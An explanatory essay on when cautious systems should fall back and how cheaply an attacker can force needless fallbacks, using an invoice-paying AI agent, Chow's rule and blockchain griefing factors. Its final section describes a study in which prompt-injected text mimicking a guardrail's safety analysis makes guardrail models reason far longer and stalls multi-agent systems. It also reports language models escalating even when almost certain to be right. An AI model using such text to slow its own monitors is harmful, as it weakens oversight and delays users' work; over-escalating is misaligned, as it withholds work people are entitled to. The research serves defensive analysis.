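# The cost of a false fallback as a measure of an adversary's leverage over cautious systems

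## How a cautious system decides when to stop

Many automated systems have a fallback, which is what they do instead of their task when they judge the risk too high, such as stopping, refusing, handing the matter to a person or switching to a weaker mode. Fallbacks prevent harm, but they also delay work or leave it undone. Anyone who can make a hazard seem likely can cause that loss on purpose. The cost of a needless fallback, relative to an adversary's cost of provoking it, therefore measures the adversary's power over a cautious system. This measure depends on the older and simpler problem of how often a system with no adversaries should stop.

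A household smoke alarm can be wrong in two ways. It can sound when there is no fire, which is a false alarm, or stay silent during a fire, which is a miss. Johnson et al. (2013) point out that manufacturers deliberately make smoke alarms sensitive enough to go off over burnt toast. Particles from toast and from a burning sofa can produce similar sensor readings, and a miss is much worse than a false alarm. A family that leaves the house because of the toast has made a false fallback, meaning a fallback with no hazard behind it. The term covers both honest mistakes and deliberate provocation.

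The base rate is how common the hazard is before considering the evidence in a particular case. The caution threshold is the estimated probability of hazard above which the system falls back.

AI companies face the same choice. When Anthropic launched its language model Claude Fable 5, it put smaller AI systems, called classifiers, in front of the model to catch dangerous requests about biology. When a classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a "fallback". Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it knowingly blocked almost all biology questions at launch, including harmless ones, because misuse could be catastrophic. An update in August 2026 cut these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic still has the classifier block some requests that are very likely benign, as a safety margin.

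### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out multistep tasks by itself, to pay its suppliers' invoices. When an invoice looks fraudulent, the agent halts for 20 minutes while a person checks it. Paying a fraudulent invoice costs the company $10,000 (the hazard loss, H), and each halt costs $100 (the stopping cost, S). In an ordinary month, the agent halts for one real fraud (h = 1) and nine honest invoices that look fraudulent (f = 9).

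The set-up is close to current practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents wait for human confirmation before irreversible actions, including purchases. It also recommends that they escalate when their estimated chance of success falls below a set level or the cost exceeds a spending limit. An agent following the strictest version of this advice would ask about every payment, whereas the invoice agent decides based only on its estimated chance of success.

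Four outcomes are possible for each invoice:

| | Invoice is fraudulent | Invoice is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops | $100 (true alarm) | $100 (false alarm) |
| Agent pays | $10,000 (miss) | $0 |

Ten halts a month cost $1,000 and prevent one $10,000 loss, so the agent's caution saves the company a net $9,000 a month even though nine of the ten halts prevent nothing.

### The threshold

Let p be the agent's estimate, once it has read an invoice, of the probability that the invoice is fraudulent. If the agent pays, the company loses H with probability p and otherwise loses nothing, so the expected loss is p × H. If the agent stops, the company loses S either way. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

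p × H > S, or equivalently p > S/H.

With the figures above, the caution threshold is $100/$10,000, or 1%. An invoice with a 0.4% chance of fraud carries an expected loss of $40, which does not justify spending $100 to check it. At 3%, the expected loss is $300, so the check is worth its cost. Weather forecasters use the same ratio of precaution cost to avoidable loss to decide when a forecast justifies action.

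An agent does not read p straight off the page, however. It starts from a base rate and adjusts for what it sees: a new bank account, say, or an unfamiliar sender. Signal detection theory, the study of how to tell real signals from noise, therefore states the rule in terms of the evidence. Write b for the base rate and x for the evidence. The agent should stop when

P(x | fraud) / P(x | honest) > (1 − b)/b × S/(H − S).

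The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more often this evidence turns up with fraudulent invoices than with honest ones. The first factor on the right is the odds against fraud before any evidence, and the second is the 1% threshold written as odds, 1 to 99. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) gives the general version, in which each of the four outcomes has its own value.

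Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices a month and one of them is fraudulent. The odds against fraud are 999 to 1, so reaching the 1% threshold requires a likelihood ratio of 999/99, or about 10. Evidence three times as common in fraudulent invoices as in honest ones would not be enough. The agent's actual alarm goes off for the one fraud and for nine of the 999 honest invoices. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 111, which raises the probability of fraud from one in a thousand to one in ten. If ten invoices in every thousand were fraudulent, the required ratio would fall to 1, and an invoice with nothing odd about it would already be at the threshold. A change in the base rate therefore affects how much evidence the agent needs to reach the 1% threshold, but not the threshold itself.

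### Why 99 false stops for one true one can be sensible

If 100 invoices each have a 1% chance of being fraudulent, on average one is a fraud and 99 are honest. Checking all of them costs $10,000, the same as the loss from one fraud. At this 1% threshold, the company breaks even with 99 false stops for each true one and comes out ahead with any fewer. The invoice agent makes nine false stops for each true one, well below that limit.

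Many people find this hard to accept. Randolph Nesse, a founder of evolutionary medicine, wrote in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, "I could not at first believe my calculations." His calculations concerned the body's defences, such as vomiting, coughing, fever and panic, which do little harm compared with the dangers they guard against. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) imagines a person who hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack is equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. The invoice agent example uses the same figures in dollars.

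Nesse adds that 99% of such flights will be false alarms, which is a little too strong. That figure holds for noises right at the threshold. Louder noises mean lions more often, so the share of false alarms over all flights is lower than 99%. *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse's earlier and fuller treatment, includes this qualification. With a flight cost of 300 kilocalories and an attack cost of 300,000, it says there will be 999 false alarms in every 1,000 flights "at this response threshold".

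A high count of false alarms does not by itself show that the threshold is too low. A doctor who sees only a patient's useless coughing may suppress it, usually without harm, but occasionally a surgical patient whose cough is suppressed gets pneumonia. A manager who sees only nine pointless halts a month may likewise be tempted to suppress the invoice agent's halts. The safe way to reduce false alarms is to get better evidence. Nesse notes that when signal and noise are easier to tell apart, false alarms fall without any loss of protection. Anthropic describes its August update in the same way, saying that retraining made the classifier better at separating benign questions from dangerous ones.

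Engineers working on pattern recognition had reached the same rule by the time Chow published *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The paper considers a classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs, that can also abstain. A wrong label has a cost of 1, a right label has a cost of 0, and an abstention has a cost c somewhere in between. The best policy, now called Chow's rule, is to abstain unless the most probable label has a probability above 1 − c. With the invoice agent's costs, c is 0.01, so the classifier should assign a label only when that probability is above 99%.

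*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) explains that, with two labels, Chow's rule abstains when p is between c and 1 − c. The invoice agent uses only the lower edge of this band. It has no authority to declare an invoice fraudulent, so it sends every invoice with a fraud probability of 1% or more to a person. The paper also shows that each edge is an ordinary classification problem in which the two kinds of error have different costs. A system can therefore follow Chow's rule without knowing p exactly, so long as it knows which side of the edge p is on. This helps because probability estimates from deep neural networks are often unreliable. It also means that the invoice agent responds in the same way to a 2% suspicion of fraud as to a 90% one.

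### What the rule takes for granted

This threshold is correct only if a stop averts the whole loss. If the person who checks the invoice catches only 80% of frauds, a stop saves an average of $8,000 on a real fraud instead of $10,000, and the threshold rises to 1.25%. It rises more if the checker can also spoil a case that would have gone well. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior AI agent that can pass its task to a senior one, which gets the answer right with probability q. At the last step, the junior should escalate when its estimated chance of being right is below q minus the ratio of the escalation fee to the loss from an error. For the invoice agent, the threshold becomes (1 − q) + S/H, so a checker who is right 98% of the time would raise it from 1% to 3%.

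It also assumes that every stop costs the same S, whether or not the invoice turns out to be fraudulent. That is reasonable at ten halts a month, but less so when one person must handle many halts. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), several agents share a human who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period, so the right moment for one agent to ask depends on what the others need. An agent with other work can carry on while it waits, so it can lose less by asking than that paper implies. The invoice agent, however, stands idle for its 20 minutes.

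Third, the rule treats each decision as if it were the only one, an assumption that is easier to overlook. Trimmer and colleagues dropped it in their model of an animal that must build up ten units of food reserves before it can breed. The animal uses one unit per time step and finds two when it forages. It dies if it forages while a predator is present, or if its reserves run out. According to the standard theory, and to Nesse, more predators should make the animal quicker to flee. But in the model, raising the chance of a predator from 5% to 20% made it best to flee less readily, because fleeing uses up reserves and the animal then has to forage later in a world that is just as dangerous.

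This damages the S/H rule only to the extent that a stop leaves the system worse placed for its next decision. Trimmer and colleagues note that the standard result returns if fleeing does not deplete the reserves. Ten $100 halts a month do not weaken a company in that way, so the simple rule holds for the invoice agent. The rule would be less reliable if halts accumulated until suppliers stopped delivering.

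Finally, the rule works only if the system estimates p well and applies the threshold to it, and current AI models do neither reliably. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove the same cost-ratio rule for a language model that can either act on its own prediction or escalate to a person. The model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the two costs, which is 99% for the invoice agent. They then gave eight models decisions about hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments and film preferences, told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, and recorded when it escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at an accuracy of about 53%. Four other models reached that point only above 90%, and for two of these, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted figure passed 100%, which implies that they would usually escalate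 even when certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the result, so a company that switches models may greatly change its caution threshold without noticing.

Most of the models also overestimated their own accuracy, in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. If the invoice agent underestimates the probability of fraud by two percentage points, it stops only when the true probability passes 3%, and the company bears the loss on invoices where that probability is between 1% and 3%.

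Instructions helped only in part. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as an escalation raised its share of correct choices from 62% to just 64%, and also letting it reason at length raised the share to 79%. After training on worked examples of how to calculate when to escalate, it made almost no mistakes when given the accuracy figure, but was right only about 84% of the time without it. Estimating accuracy seems harder to teach than the threshold arithmetic that uses the estimate.

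### Deferring to a mentor

In the invoice example, stopping has a fixed cost. Often, though, a system that stops hands the decision to another decision-maker, who may do better or worse. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the general rule that a system should defer when its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. The S/H rule is the special case in which the expert never errs and asking costs S.

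In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2020) arrive at a threshold differently, using an agent that does not weigh expected losses. They wanted the agent to avoid disasters that nobody had thought to describe to it. It is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. It is also a mathematical ideal that takes too much computation to run except in very simple worlds. The agent keeps a large collection of world-models, which are hypotheses about how its surroundings work, and updates the probability of each as it observes more. A mentor, perhaps a human, can choose an action on its behalf.

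At each step, the agent ranks its world-models from most to least probable and keeps the top ones until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold, β, which sets how pessimistic the agent is. It judges each plan by how it would turn out in the worst of these models, and picks the plan with the best worst case. It then draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers whenever its worst-case reward is zero.

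A simplified version of the invoice problem shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose the agent gives a 97% probability to an invoice being honest and 3% to it being fraudulent. If β is 0.95, the honest hypothesis covers enough belief alone, and the agent ignores the possibility of fraud. If β is 0.98, it doesn't, so the agent adds fraud to the set of hypotheses it considers and judges payment as though the fraud were certain. The threshold is a fraud probability of 1 − β. A β of 0.99 would put it at 1%, the same as S/H, but the designer picks β for safety, and nothing ties it to that ratio of costs. Even above the threshold, the agent may not defer, because it may find another plan with an acceptable worst case, such as leaving the invoice unpaid.

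The safety argument is similar. For any disaster that has never happened, the collection includes a world-model that matches reality until the disaster occurs and then gives zero reward forever. No observation can rule this model out before the disaster happens. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set, so every plan that leads to the disaster has a worst case of zero, and the agent either chooses something else or hands over to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent's own action never causes such a disaster for the first time approaches 1 as β approaches 1.

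They also prove that, despite its caution, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would in the long run, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. It defers less over time because it keeps learning until the models it takes seriously all predict much the same thing, whereas the invoice agent goes on making nine false stops every month. These guarantees require that the true world be among the agent's hypotheses and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They hold only in the limit of infinite time and don't limit how many deferrals come first.

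Cohen and Hutter remark that the agent, judging by its formula, seems to believe there is an adversary in its environment. That imagined adversary makes the world as bad as it plausibly could be, but a real one might prefer to leave the world as it is and make it look bad. Smoke detectors already have this problem, and *Invisible Smoke* examines their security against deliberate electromagnetic interference. The invoice agent's nine false alarms a month are accidents, and the S/H rule assumes that all false alarms are accidental. An attacker can set off a false alarm by pushing the agent's estimated probability of fraud past 1%, which costs the company $100 each time. How serious that is depends on the attacker's leverage, which is the company's cost divided by the attacker's, and on whether a threshold that suits accidental alarms is still right when some are deliberate.

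## Leverage: the victim's cost divided by the attacker's

Suppose a stranger emails the invoice agent a fake invoice that looks suspicious enough to halt it. The stranger does not expect anyone to pay the invoice and wants only the halt. An input made for this purpose is a hostile trigger. Preparing and sending it costs the stranger $0.50, counting effort and expected punishment, and this is the trigger cost, k. The halt costs the company $100, as any halt does. Leverage, L, is the stopping cost divided by the trigger cost:

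L = S/k = $100/$0.50 = 200.

Every dollar the attacker spends costs the company $200.

The hazard loss H affects leverage through the attacker's cost, although it does not appear in the formula. The caution threshold is S/H, so an agent guarding against a $100,000 fraud would halt at a 0.1% suspicion instead of 1%. A less convincing fake would then be enough to stop it, and such fakes are usually cheaper to make. Adversaries therefore tend to have high leverage over systems that guard against the worst hazards, even when each stop costs those systems no more than it costs the invoice agent.

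### Griefing factors

Designers of blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator, have used the same ratio for years. They call it the griefing factor, after the video-game slang for players who spoil the game for others without gaining anything. The measure comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum. Under the definition in *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018), a system has a griefing factor of N if an attacker can give up $1 to make the other participants lose $N. Leverage is the griefing factor of a false fallback. *The Triangle of Harm* (Buterin, 2019), first posted in 2017, sets the design goal of putting an upper bound on the ratio for every category of attack.

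George (2023), in *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*, illustrates the idea with a game in which Alice and Bob each choose move A or B. Neither can do better than A, whatever the other does. But Alice can play B even when she expects Bob to play A. She then misses out on $1 and Bob misses out on $2, so the griefing factor is 2.

Whether Alice would do this depends on how much she wants to hurt Bob. George gives each player a number, λ, and assumes that the player will carry out any grief whose factor is at least λ. Alice pays $1 to make Bob lose $2, so she plays B if her λ is 2 or less, which means that each dollar he loses is worth at least 50 cents to her. For the invoice agent, an attacker has reason to act if each dollar the company loses is worth at least half a cent to them. That could include a competitor with a little to gain or a former employee with a mild grudge.

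As George explains, the measure's main advantage is that a designer can calculate it from the payoffs alone, without knowing who might attack or why. A traditional analysis of sabotage models the saboteur's reward, but the designer often cannot see that reward, as when the saboteur has bet on another market. Some attackers want no reward. George expects blockchain communities to contain "trolls" who will accept small losses to annoy others.

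Calculating the griefing factor requires no assumption about the attacker's motive, but claiming that the system is safe does. George cites Ford and Böhme's argument that open systems cannot rely on attackers being economically rational, because outside rewards can make any behaviour rational. Such systems would have to withstand attackers who might do anything. George replies that low griefing factors restore some economic security, provided that there is a known upper bound on what an attacker could gain from outside. With a factor of 2, it may be reasonable to assume that nobody values each dollar the victim loses at 50 cents, but with a leverage of 200, the company would have to assume that nobody values it at even half a cent.

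### Why some factor must be at least one

The obvious remedy is to make attackers pay for the harm they do, which requires identifying them. Buterin identified an obstacle called speaker–listener equivalence. When a message fails to arrive, an outside observer often cannot tell whether the speaker kept silent or the listener ignored it.

Suppose such a failure costs the speaker $a and the listener $b. The griefing factor is b/a if the speaker caused the failure on purpose and a/b if the listener did. The two factors multiply to one, so they cannot both be below one. The designer can change the penalties, but the system cannot determine who was at fault, so the same penalties apply in both cases and lowering one factor raises the other.

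Ethereum's validators put down deposits and vote on which entries to accept. In a simplified example, 100 validators each earn $1 per round, and half of them appear to be offline. They may have gone offline, or the other half may be censoring them by refusing to include their votes. If the system pays the visible half in full, censorship costs the censors nothing and the griefing factor is infinite. Buterin's remedy is to scale everyone's reward by the share of validators whose votes appear. The visible 50 then earn 50 cents each and lose $25 between them, while the missing 50 lose $50. The griefing factor is therefore 2 if the visible half are censors, and 1/2 if the missing half went offline out of spite. *Serenity Design Rationale*, which explains Ethereum's design choices, says the purpose of this collective reward is to bound griefing factors.

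Taking $50 from each side would make both factors exactly one, which is the lowest the larger factor can be. *The governance / fairness tradeoff in Casper*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, explains why designers hesitate to punish both sides heavily. Taking part is voluntary, and honest validators will leave a system that fines them for other people's misconduct, so an attacker can drive them out by causing trouble.

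A company that tried to solve the invoice problem with fines would meet the same obstacle. Suppose it charged suppliers $100 whenever one of their invoices caused a halt. The fee would cover the cost of the halt, so a supplier could no longer hurt the company by sending odd-looking invoices on purpose. But the company could now halt honest invoices at no cost to itself and charge the supplier $100 each time. If nobody can tell whether a provocative invoice or an oversensitive agent caused a halt, the fine only transfers the leverage from the supplier to the company.

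Better evidence of who is at fault would justify heavier penalties. Buterin's 2020 talk *Beyond 51% attacks* described how a majority could censor messages while seeming to suffer from ordinary network delay. The attackers publish the unwanted messages themselves, but a second too late. The proposed defence has computers on the network record which blocks arrived on time, which would identify attackers more reliably. Such records have limits, however. According to a16z crypto's *‘Accountable liveness’*, a protocol can identify who stalled a system if most participants are honest and the network delivers messages on time more often than not. If delays are more common than timely delivery, no protocol can do it.

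The company has one advantage over a blockchain here, because a person inspects every halted invoice and can usually tell whether it is fake. The inspection can show that the halt was needless, but not who sent the invoice.

### Two older measures

Security researchers were comparing attackers' and defenders' costs before blockchains existed. Around 2000, the computer scientist Catherine Meadows developed a framework for analysing denial of service, in which an attacker makes a service unavailable by using up its resources. The analyst assigns a cost to each step either side takes in a network protocol. At each point where the attacker could break off, the analyst compares the two sides' costs so far and checks whether the designer has agreed to tolerate that combination. A server that carries out a heavy calculation for any stranger who sends it a short message would probably fail this check.

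Meadows keeps the two costs as a pair instead of dividing one by the other. A designer using the framework can tolerate a $100 loss that costs the attacker $50 and reject a $100,000 loss that costs the attacker $50,000, although the ratio is 2 in both cases. But a single ratio makes systems easier to compare, whereas with pairs the designer must decide which are acceptable, and two designers may disagree.

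Network engineers use a simpler measure for floods of unwanted traffic. In one common kind of flood, the attacker sends short requests to other people's servers and forges the victim's address as the return address, so the servers send long replies to the victim. The amplification factor is the size of the replies divided by the size of the requests. It is over 500 for one command in older versions of the Network Time Protocol, which computers use to set their clocks.

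The amplification factor is a ratio of two byte counts, so an engineer can measure it in a laboratory without estimating harm. But a flood that cuts off a small office may make no difference to a large data centre, even though the amplification factor is the same for both. Leverage is harder to measure because it requires an estimate of the harm, but that estimate makes it useful to someone deciding how cautious a system should be.

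### Putting a price on delay

Most of these examples concern lost money or capacity, but a false fallback mainly causes delay. George describes several "delay griefs", in which an attacker gives something up to delay others.

The clearest case is Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions outside Ethereum and periodically reports the results to it. If two participants report different results, a step-by-step procedure narrows their disagreement to a single calculation, which Ethereum checks. An attacker can start this procedure by staking money on a false result, then take the maximum time allowed at every step. The attacker eventually loses the stake, but meanwhile the correct result has to wait because the network, like the invoice agent, pauses when something might be wrong.

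Kleros, a service in which randomly chosen groups of token holders settle disputes, has a similar weakness. A losing party can postpone the decision by appealing without good grounds, at the cost of the appeal fee. Some online registries let anyone challenge a new entry by putting down a deposit. A frivolous challenger loses the deposit, but the entry has to wait for a ruling.

The designers of these systems choose the fee or the deposit, so they largely decide what the attacker pays. The invoice company's attacker pays only what it costs to send an email. The company could ask unfamiliar senders for a $5 deposit and refund it when an invoice proves genuine. This would raise the trigger cost to $5.50 and reduce leverage from 200 to about 18. A larger deposit would reduce leverage further but would discourage more honest suppliers. Arbitrum has the same difficulty, because an honest participant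 who wants to correct a false result must also have money to stake.

Arbitrum's newer dispute protocol, BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay), makes it expensive for an attacker to delay a result and limits how long the delay can last. Under the older arrangement, each dispute was between two participants, so an attacker with enough money could prolong the delay by starting one dispute after another. BoLD settles all the rival claims about a result together, within a maximum time, however many stakes the attacker is prepared to lose. Anyone who proposes a result on the main Arbitrum network must put down a bond of 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and loses it if the result is false.

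Ethereum's designers had a comparable aim for cases where automatic rules fail and the community has to decide which version of the ledger to trust. The Casper discussion describes this fallback to human judgement as expensive and risky. The stated goal was a mechanism that could be proven to ensure that "it costs at least $X to trigger a governance event". Such a guarantee sets a minimum for k, the amount an attacker must spend to force a fallback, but does not show how much the fallback would cost everyone else.

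### How long an attacker can keep the agent stopped

Leverage describes the effect of each dollar but not how much of the system's time an attacker can take away. Exploitable paralysis is the share of working time for which an attacker with a given budget can keep the system stopped:

exploitable paralysis = min(1, spending per hour ÷ k × length of a stop in hours).

Dividing spending by k gives the number of triggers per hour, and multiplying that by the length of a stop in hours gives the share of time the agent loses, which cannot exceed 1. Each of the invoice agent's stops lasts 20 minutes, so three triggers an hour are enough to keep it stopped continuously.

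| Attacker spends per hour | Triggers per hour | Share of time stopped | Company loses per hour | Loss per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 1 | 33% | $100 | $200 |
| $1.00 | 2 | 67% | $200 | $200 |
| $1.50 | 3 | 100% | $300 | $200 |
| $3.00 | 6 | 100% | $300 | $100 |
| $15.00 | 30 | 100% | $300 | $20 |

An attacker who spends $1.50 an hour can keep the agent from paying anyone, which costs the company $300 an hour. Spending more does no further damage, because the extra fakes arrive when the agent has already stopped. At $15 an hour, the attacker does only $20 of damage per dollar spent, but the company still loses $300 an hour.

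The formula assumes the attacker can tell when the agent has started working again and sends the next fake at that moment. An attacker who sends fakes at random times wastes some of them. At an average of three an hour, random fakes would keep the agent stopped half the time. Keeping it stopped 90% of the time would take 27 an hour, which is still cheap at $13.50 an hour.

Leverage also depends on how the company handles suspicious invoices that arrive during a halt. The table covers the case where the person checking deals with them in the same 20 minutes. If each one needs its own 20-minute check and the agent stays halted until the queue is empty, six fakes sent in one hour stop it for two hours, so the attacker's extra spending prolongs the halt.

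Each hour of the invoice agent's paralysis costs the attacker $1.50, however long the attack lasts. Stopping Ethereum costs the attacker more with each additional day, and the attacker eventually loses the power to continue. If more than a third of Ethereum's validators go offline, the network can no longer finalise blocks (make them practically irreversible). The missing validators then start to lose their deposits, and their total losses grow with the square of the time. *Serenity Design Rationale* puts these losses at 1% after 2.6 days, 10% after 8.4 days and 50% after 21 days. If half the validators are missing, the 21-day loss shrinks their share of all deposits to a third, and the network can finalise blocks again without them.

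### Where the ratio can mislead

Leverage can be high even when the total loss is small. A system that loses one cent per false stop, when each stop costs the attacker a thousandth of a cent, has a leverage of 1,000. That is five times the invoice agent's leverage, but a thousand false stops would cost the system only $10. Similarly, in George's analysis of Ethereum, the basic reward cancels out of the griefing factors, so a tenfold increase in every payment would make the losses ten times larger but leave the factors unchanged.

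The ratio does show which side can afford to continue for longer. If the company and the attacker each set aside $1,000, the company runs out of money after ten halts, which cost the attacker $5. Judging how much harm is possible also requires knowing the largest loss an attacker can cause in a given period. For the invoice agent, this is $300 an hour, or $48,000 in a month of 160 working hours. Causing that monthly loss would cost the attacker $240. The agent's caution saves the company $9,000 in an ordinary month, and 90 fake invoices, costing the attacker $45, would cancel that saving.

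The ratio also grows without limit as the trigger cost approaches zero. Reducing k from 50 cents to one cent raises the invoice agent's leverage from 200 to 10,000, yet the company can still lose no more than $300 an hour. Very small costs are also hard to estimate. If k might be anywhere from 5 to 50 cents, leverage might be anywhere from 200 to 2,000, and a single number would be falsely precise. Reporting S and k separately, with a range for each, is better. The inverse of leverage, which is the price of a dollar of damage, is also easier to interpret when k is very small. A fall in that price from half a cent to a hundredth of a cent makes little difference to an attacker who could already afford to stop the agent all day.

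Low leverage does not protect a system from an attacker with plenty of money. At a leverage of 1/2, a government willing to spend $10 million can still do $5 million of damage, and it may consider that a bargain if the timing suits it. The useful figure against such an attacker is the total price of causing the outcome the defender most wants to prevent. According to *Serenity Design Rationale*, Ethereum's designers want to be able to claim that the most serious attacks on the ledger would require an attacker with a majority of the deposits to destroy coins worth something like hundreds of millions of dollars. An attacker can stop the invoice agent for a full working day for $12.

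So far the attacker has been paying to cause harm, but an attacker can also profit from the stop itself. *The Problem of Censorship* (Ethereum Foundation, 2015) describes a financial contract between two parties, A and B, in which B is losing money as the price moves and A can close the contract early by sending a message to the blockchain. If A sends it in time, B's expected loss is 95 ether. If B blocks the message, the price may recover, leaving B with a loss of 45 ether, or get worse, in which case B's loss is capped at 100. If the two outcomes are equally likely, B's expected loss is 72.5 ether. B would therefore pay up to 22.5 ether to block that one message at the right moment, even with no wish to harm A.

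An attacker can also profit later, when victims give up. In one case from Buterin's *Discouragement Attacks*, validators share a fixed pot of rewards, and an attacker who controls half of them can attack with a griefing factor of 3, meaning that the victims lose $3 for every $1 the attacker loses. Some victims then leave, and the remaining validators divide the pot among fewer people. Under Buterin's assumptions about how readily validators leave, the attacker and the remaining victims each get back $1.50, which puts the attacker 50 cents ahead and leaves those victims $1.50 worse off. If total rewards shrink with the square root of the number of validators, each gets back only $1 and the attacker breaks even. Ethereum adopted the square-root rule partly to reduce its exposure to such attacks.

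The ratio stops working once an attack pays for itself. Buterin treats the griefing factor as infinite when harming others is free or profitable, which is sensible because the formula would otherwise give a profitable attack a negative score, as though it were less worrying than an expensive one. The problem also arises outside simplified models. *“Zero Cost” Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* (Gans and Halaburda, 2023) shows that an attacker with majority control of a blockchain can attack it at a negative cost. An account of leverage should therefore list what an attacker could gain from a stop separately from what the stop costs to cause. A supplier who is entitled to a $40 late fee when a payment misses its deadline might well spend 50 cents to halt the agent at the right moment. Raising the trigger cost to $5.50 would deter many people with a grudge but not that supplier,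 who would lose the incentive if payments under review were exempt from the late fee.

Finally, some harms have no agreed price. If an ambulance dispatch system halts, people may die because of the delay, and the leverage will depend mainly on the value the analyst assigns to a life. George notes that griefs can do harm that is not purely monetary, and delay is the main example. The analyst can then measure the harm in its own units and only the attacker's side in money. Each dollar the attacker spends takes up 40 minutes of the invoice agent's time. For the dispatch system, the measure would be minutes of ambulance delay per dollar, and a city could use it to compare two designs without agreeing on what a minute is worth.

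## What a false stop costs the system and its users

So far the invoice agent's stopping cost has been a flat $100. That figure combines several costs, some of which a designer can change more easily than others. A stop delays work and takes up a person's time, and someone has to restart the system. It may also delay other users who depend on the same component and remove protection that the system was providing.

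Suppose the $100 consists of $50 for work delayed while the agent is idle, $40 for 20 minutes of the reviewer's time and $10 for restarting. Spread and lost protection add nothing because no other company uses the agent and no money leaves the company during a halt. In other systems, these two can exceed all the other costs.

### Delay, attention and restarting

The delay is expensive mainly because the agent stops everything. The company receives 1,000 invoices in 160 working hours, so about two more arrive during each halt and have to wait, though nobody suspects them. If the agent set the doubtful invoice aside and carried on with the others, the $50 and the $10 would disappear. S would fall to $40, and leverage would fall from 200 to 80. The caution threshold, S/H, would also fall from 1% to 0.4%, so the agent should query more invoices than before, and the reviewer would replace the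 agent as the bottleneck.

The cost of a delay seldom grows steadily with its length. Paying an invoice 20 minutes later than planned costs nothing if it is due in 30 days, but if it is due at five o'clock, the payer may lose a discount or owe a late fee.

The $40 for attention is based on a reviewer who had nothing urgent to do. The cost is higher when only a few people can clear a stop, or when clearing it takes an expert away from other work. The security company ESET warns that attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that need human review, to exploit the time people take to respond. Enough of these requests could also overload reviewers and let a real attack through.

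The invoice agent can restart easily because it just takes the next invoice. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database leaves records in two places, and somebody has to work out which copy is correct. A designer can reduce this work by letting the agent stop only between steps, or by having it save its progress first, but the agent then reacts more slowly when the hazard is real.

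### When one stop holds up other users

Many AI agents work with a guardrail, a second language model that reads each proposed action and its context, then allows or blocks the action. The agent cannot act until the guardrail answers. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates how long an attacker could make the agent wait.

The attacker in Zhou and colleagues' study can only plant text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a code file. Earlier attacks planted hard puzzles to make the model spend time solving them. Guardrails mostly ignore puzzles because they are built to judge the agent's action, and six earlier methods lengthened a guardrail's reasoning by a factor of 1.2 at most. Zhou and colleagues instead wrote text that resembles the guardrail's own procedure for analysing safety, and the guardrail treated it as more analysis to do. A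 search program generated variants, measured how long each one made a small open model reason, and developed the most effective ones further. The finished texts also worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies. Across the models tested, guardrails produced 13 to 63 times as many tokens (word fragments) as normal.

The researchers then attacked four kinds of working agent.

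| Type of agent | Software | Largest increase | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents working together | LangGraph | 148× in time | One guardrail check took more than 12 minutes |
| Web agent | BrowserGym | 131× in time | The checks for one online checkout took 22 minutes |
| Coding agent | OpenHands | 36.3× in tokens | Estimated checking time for one task rose from 2.3 to 59 minutes |
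| Desktop agent | OSWorld | 18.4× in tokens, 14.4× in time | The checks for one action took 3 minutes instead of 12 seconds |

In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues present all four peaks as increases in latency (waiting time), but in their detailed results the 36.3 and the 18.4 are increases in tokens. Typical increases were also much smaller than the peaks. The web agent's guardrail took on average 27.6 times as long per step, and for groups of agents working on legal tasks the increase in tokens averaged only 1.3 times. For the desktop result, the researchers had to force the guardrail to keep writing as well as plant text, because it normally gives a short answer. Some of the models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, were small and already old, so current guardrails may react differently.

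One experiment measured spread directly. A supervising agent gave tasks to four workers that shared one guardrail, which handled requests one at a time. When one worker read a poisoned document, its check occupied the guardrail for more than 12 minutes. The group's throughput fell by 23.3%, and the other workers waited 113 to 146 seconds although nothing was wrong with their own tasks. An estimate of S that counted only the poisoned worker would leave out most of the people affected, but multiplying that worker's delay by the number of agents would overstate the harm, because the other workers' waits were much shorter.

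The effects can also spread over time. Until somebody removes it, a poisoned file in a code repository slows down every agent that reads it, including agents working for other developers. The attacker plants one trigger, but all the resulting delays count toward the numerator.

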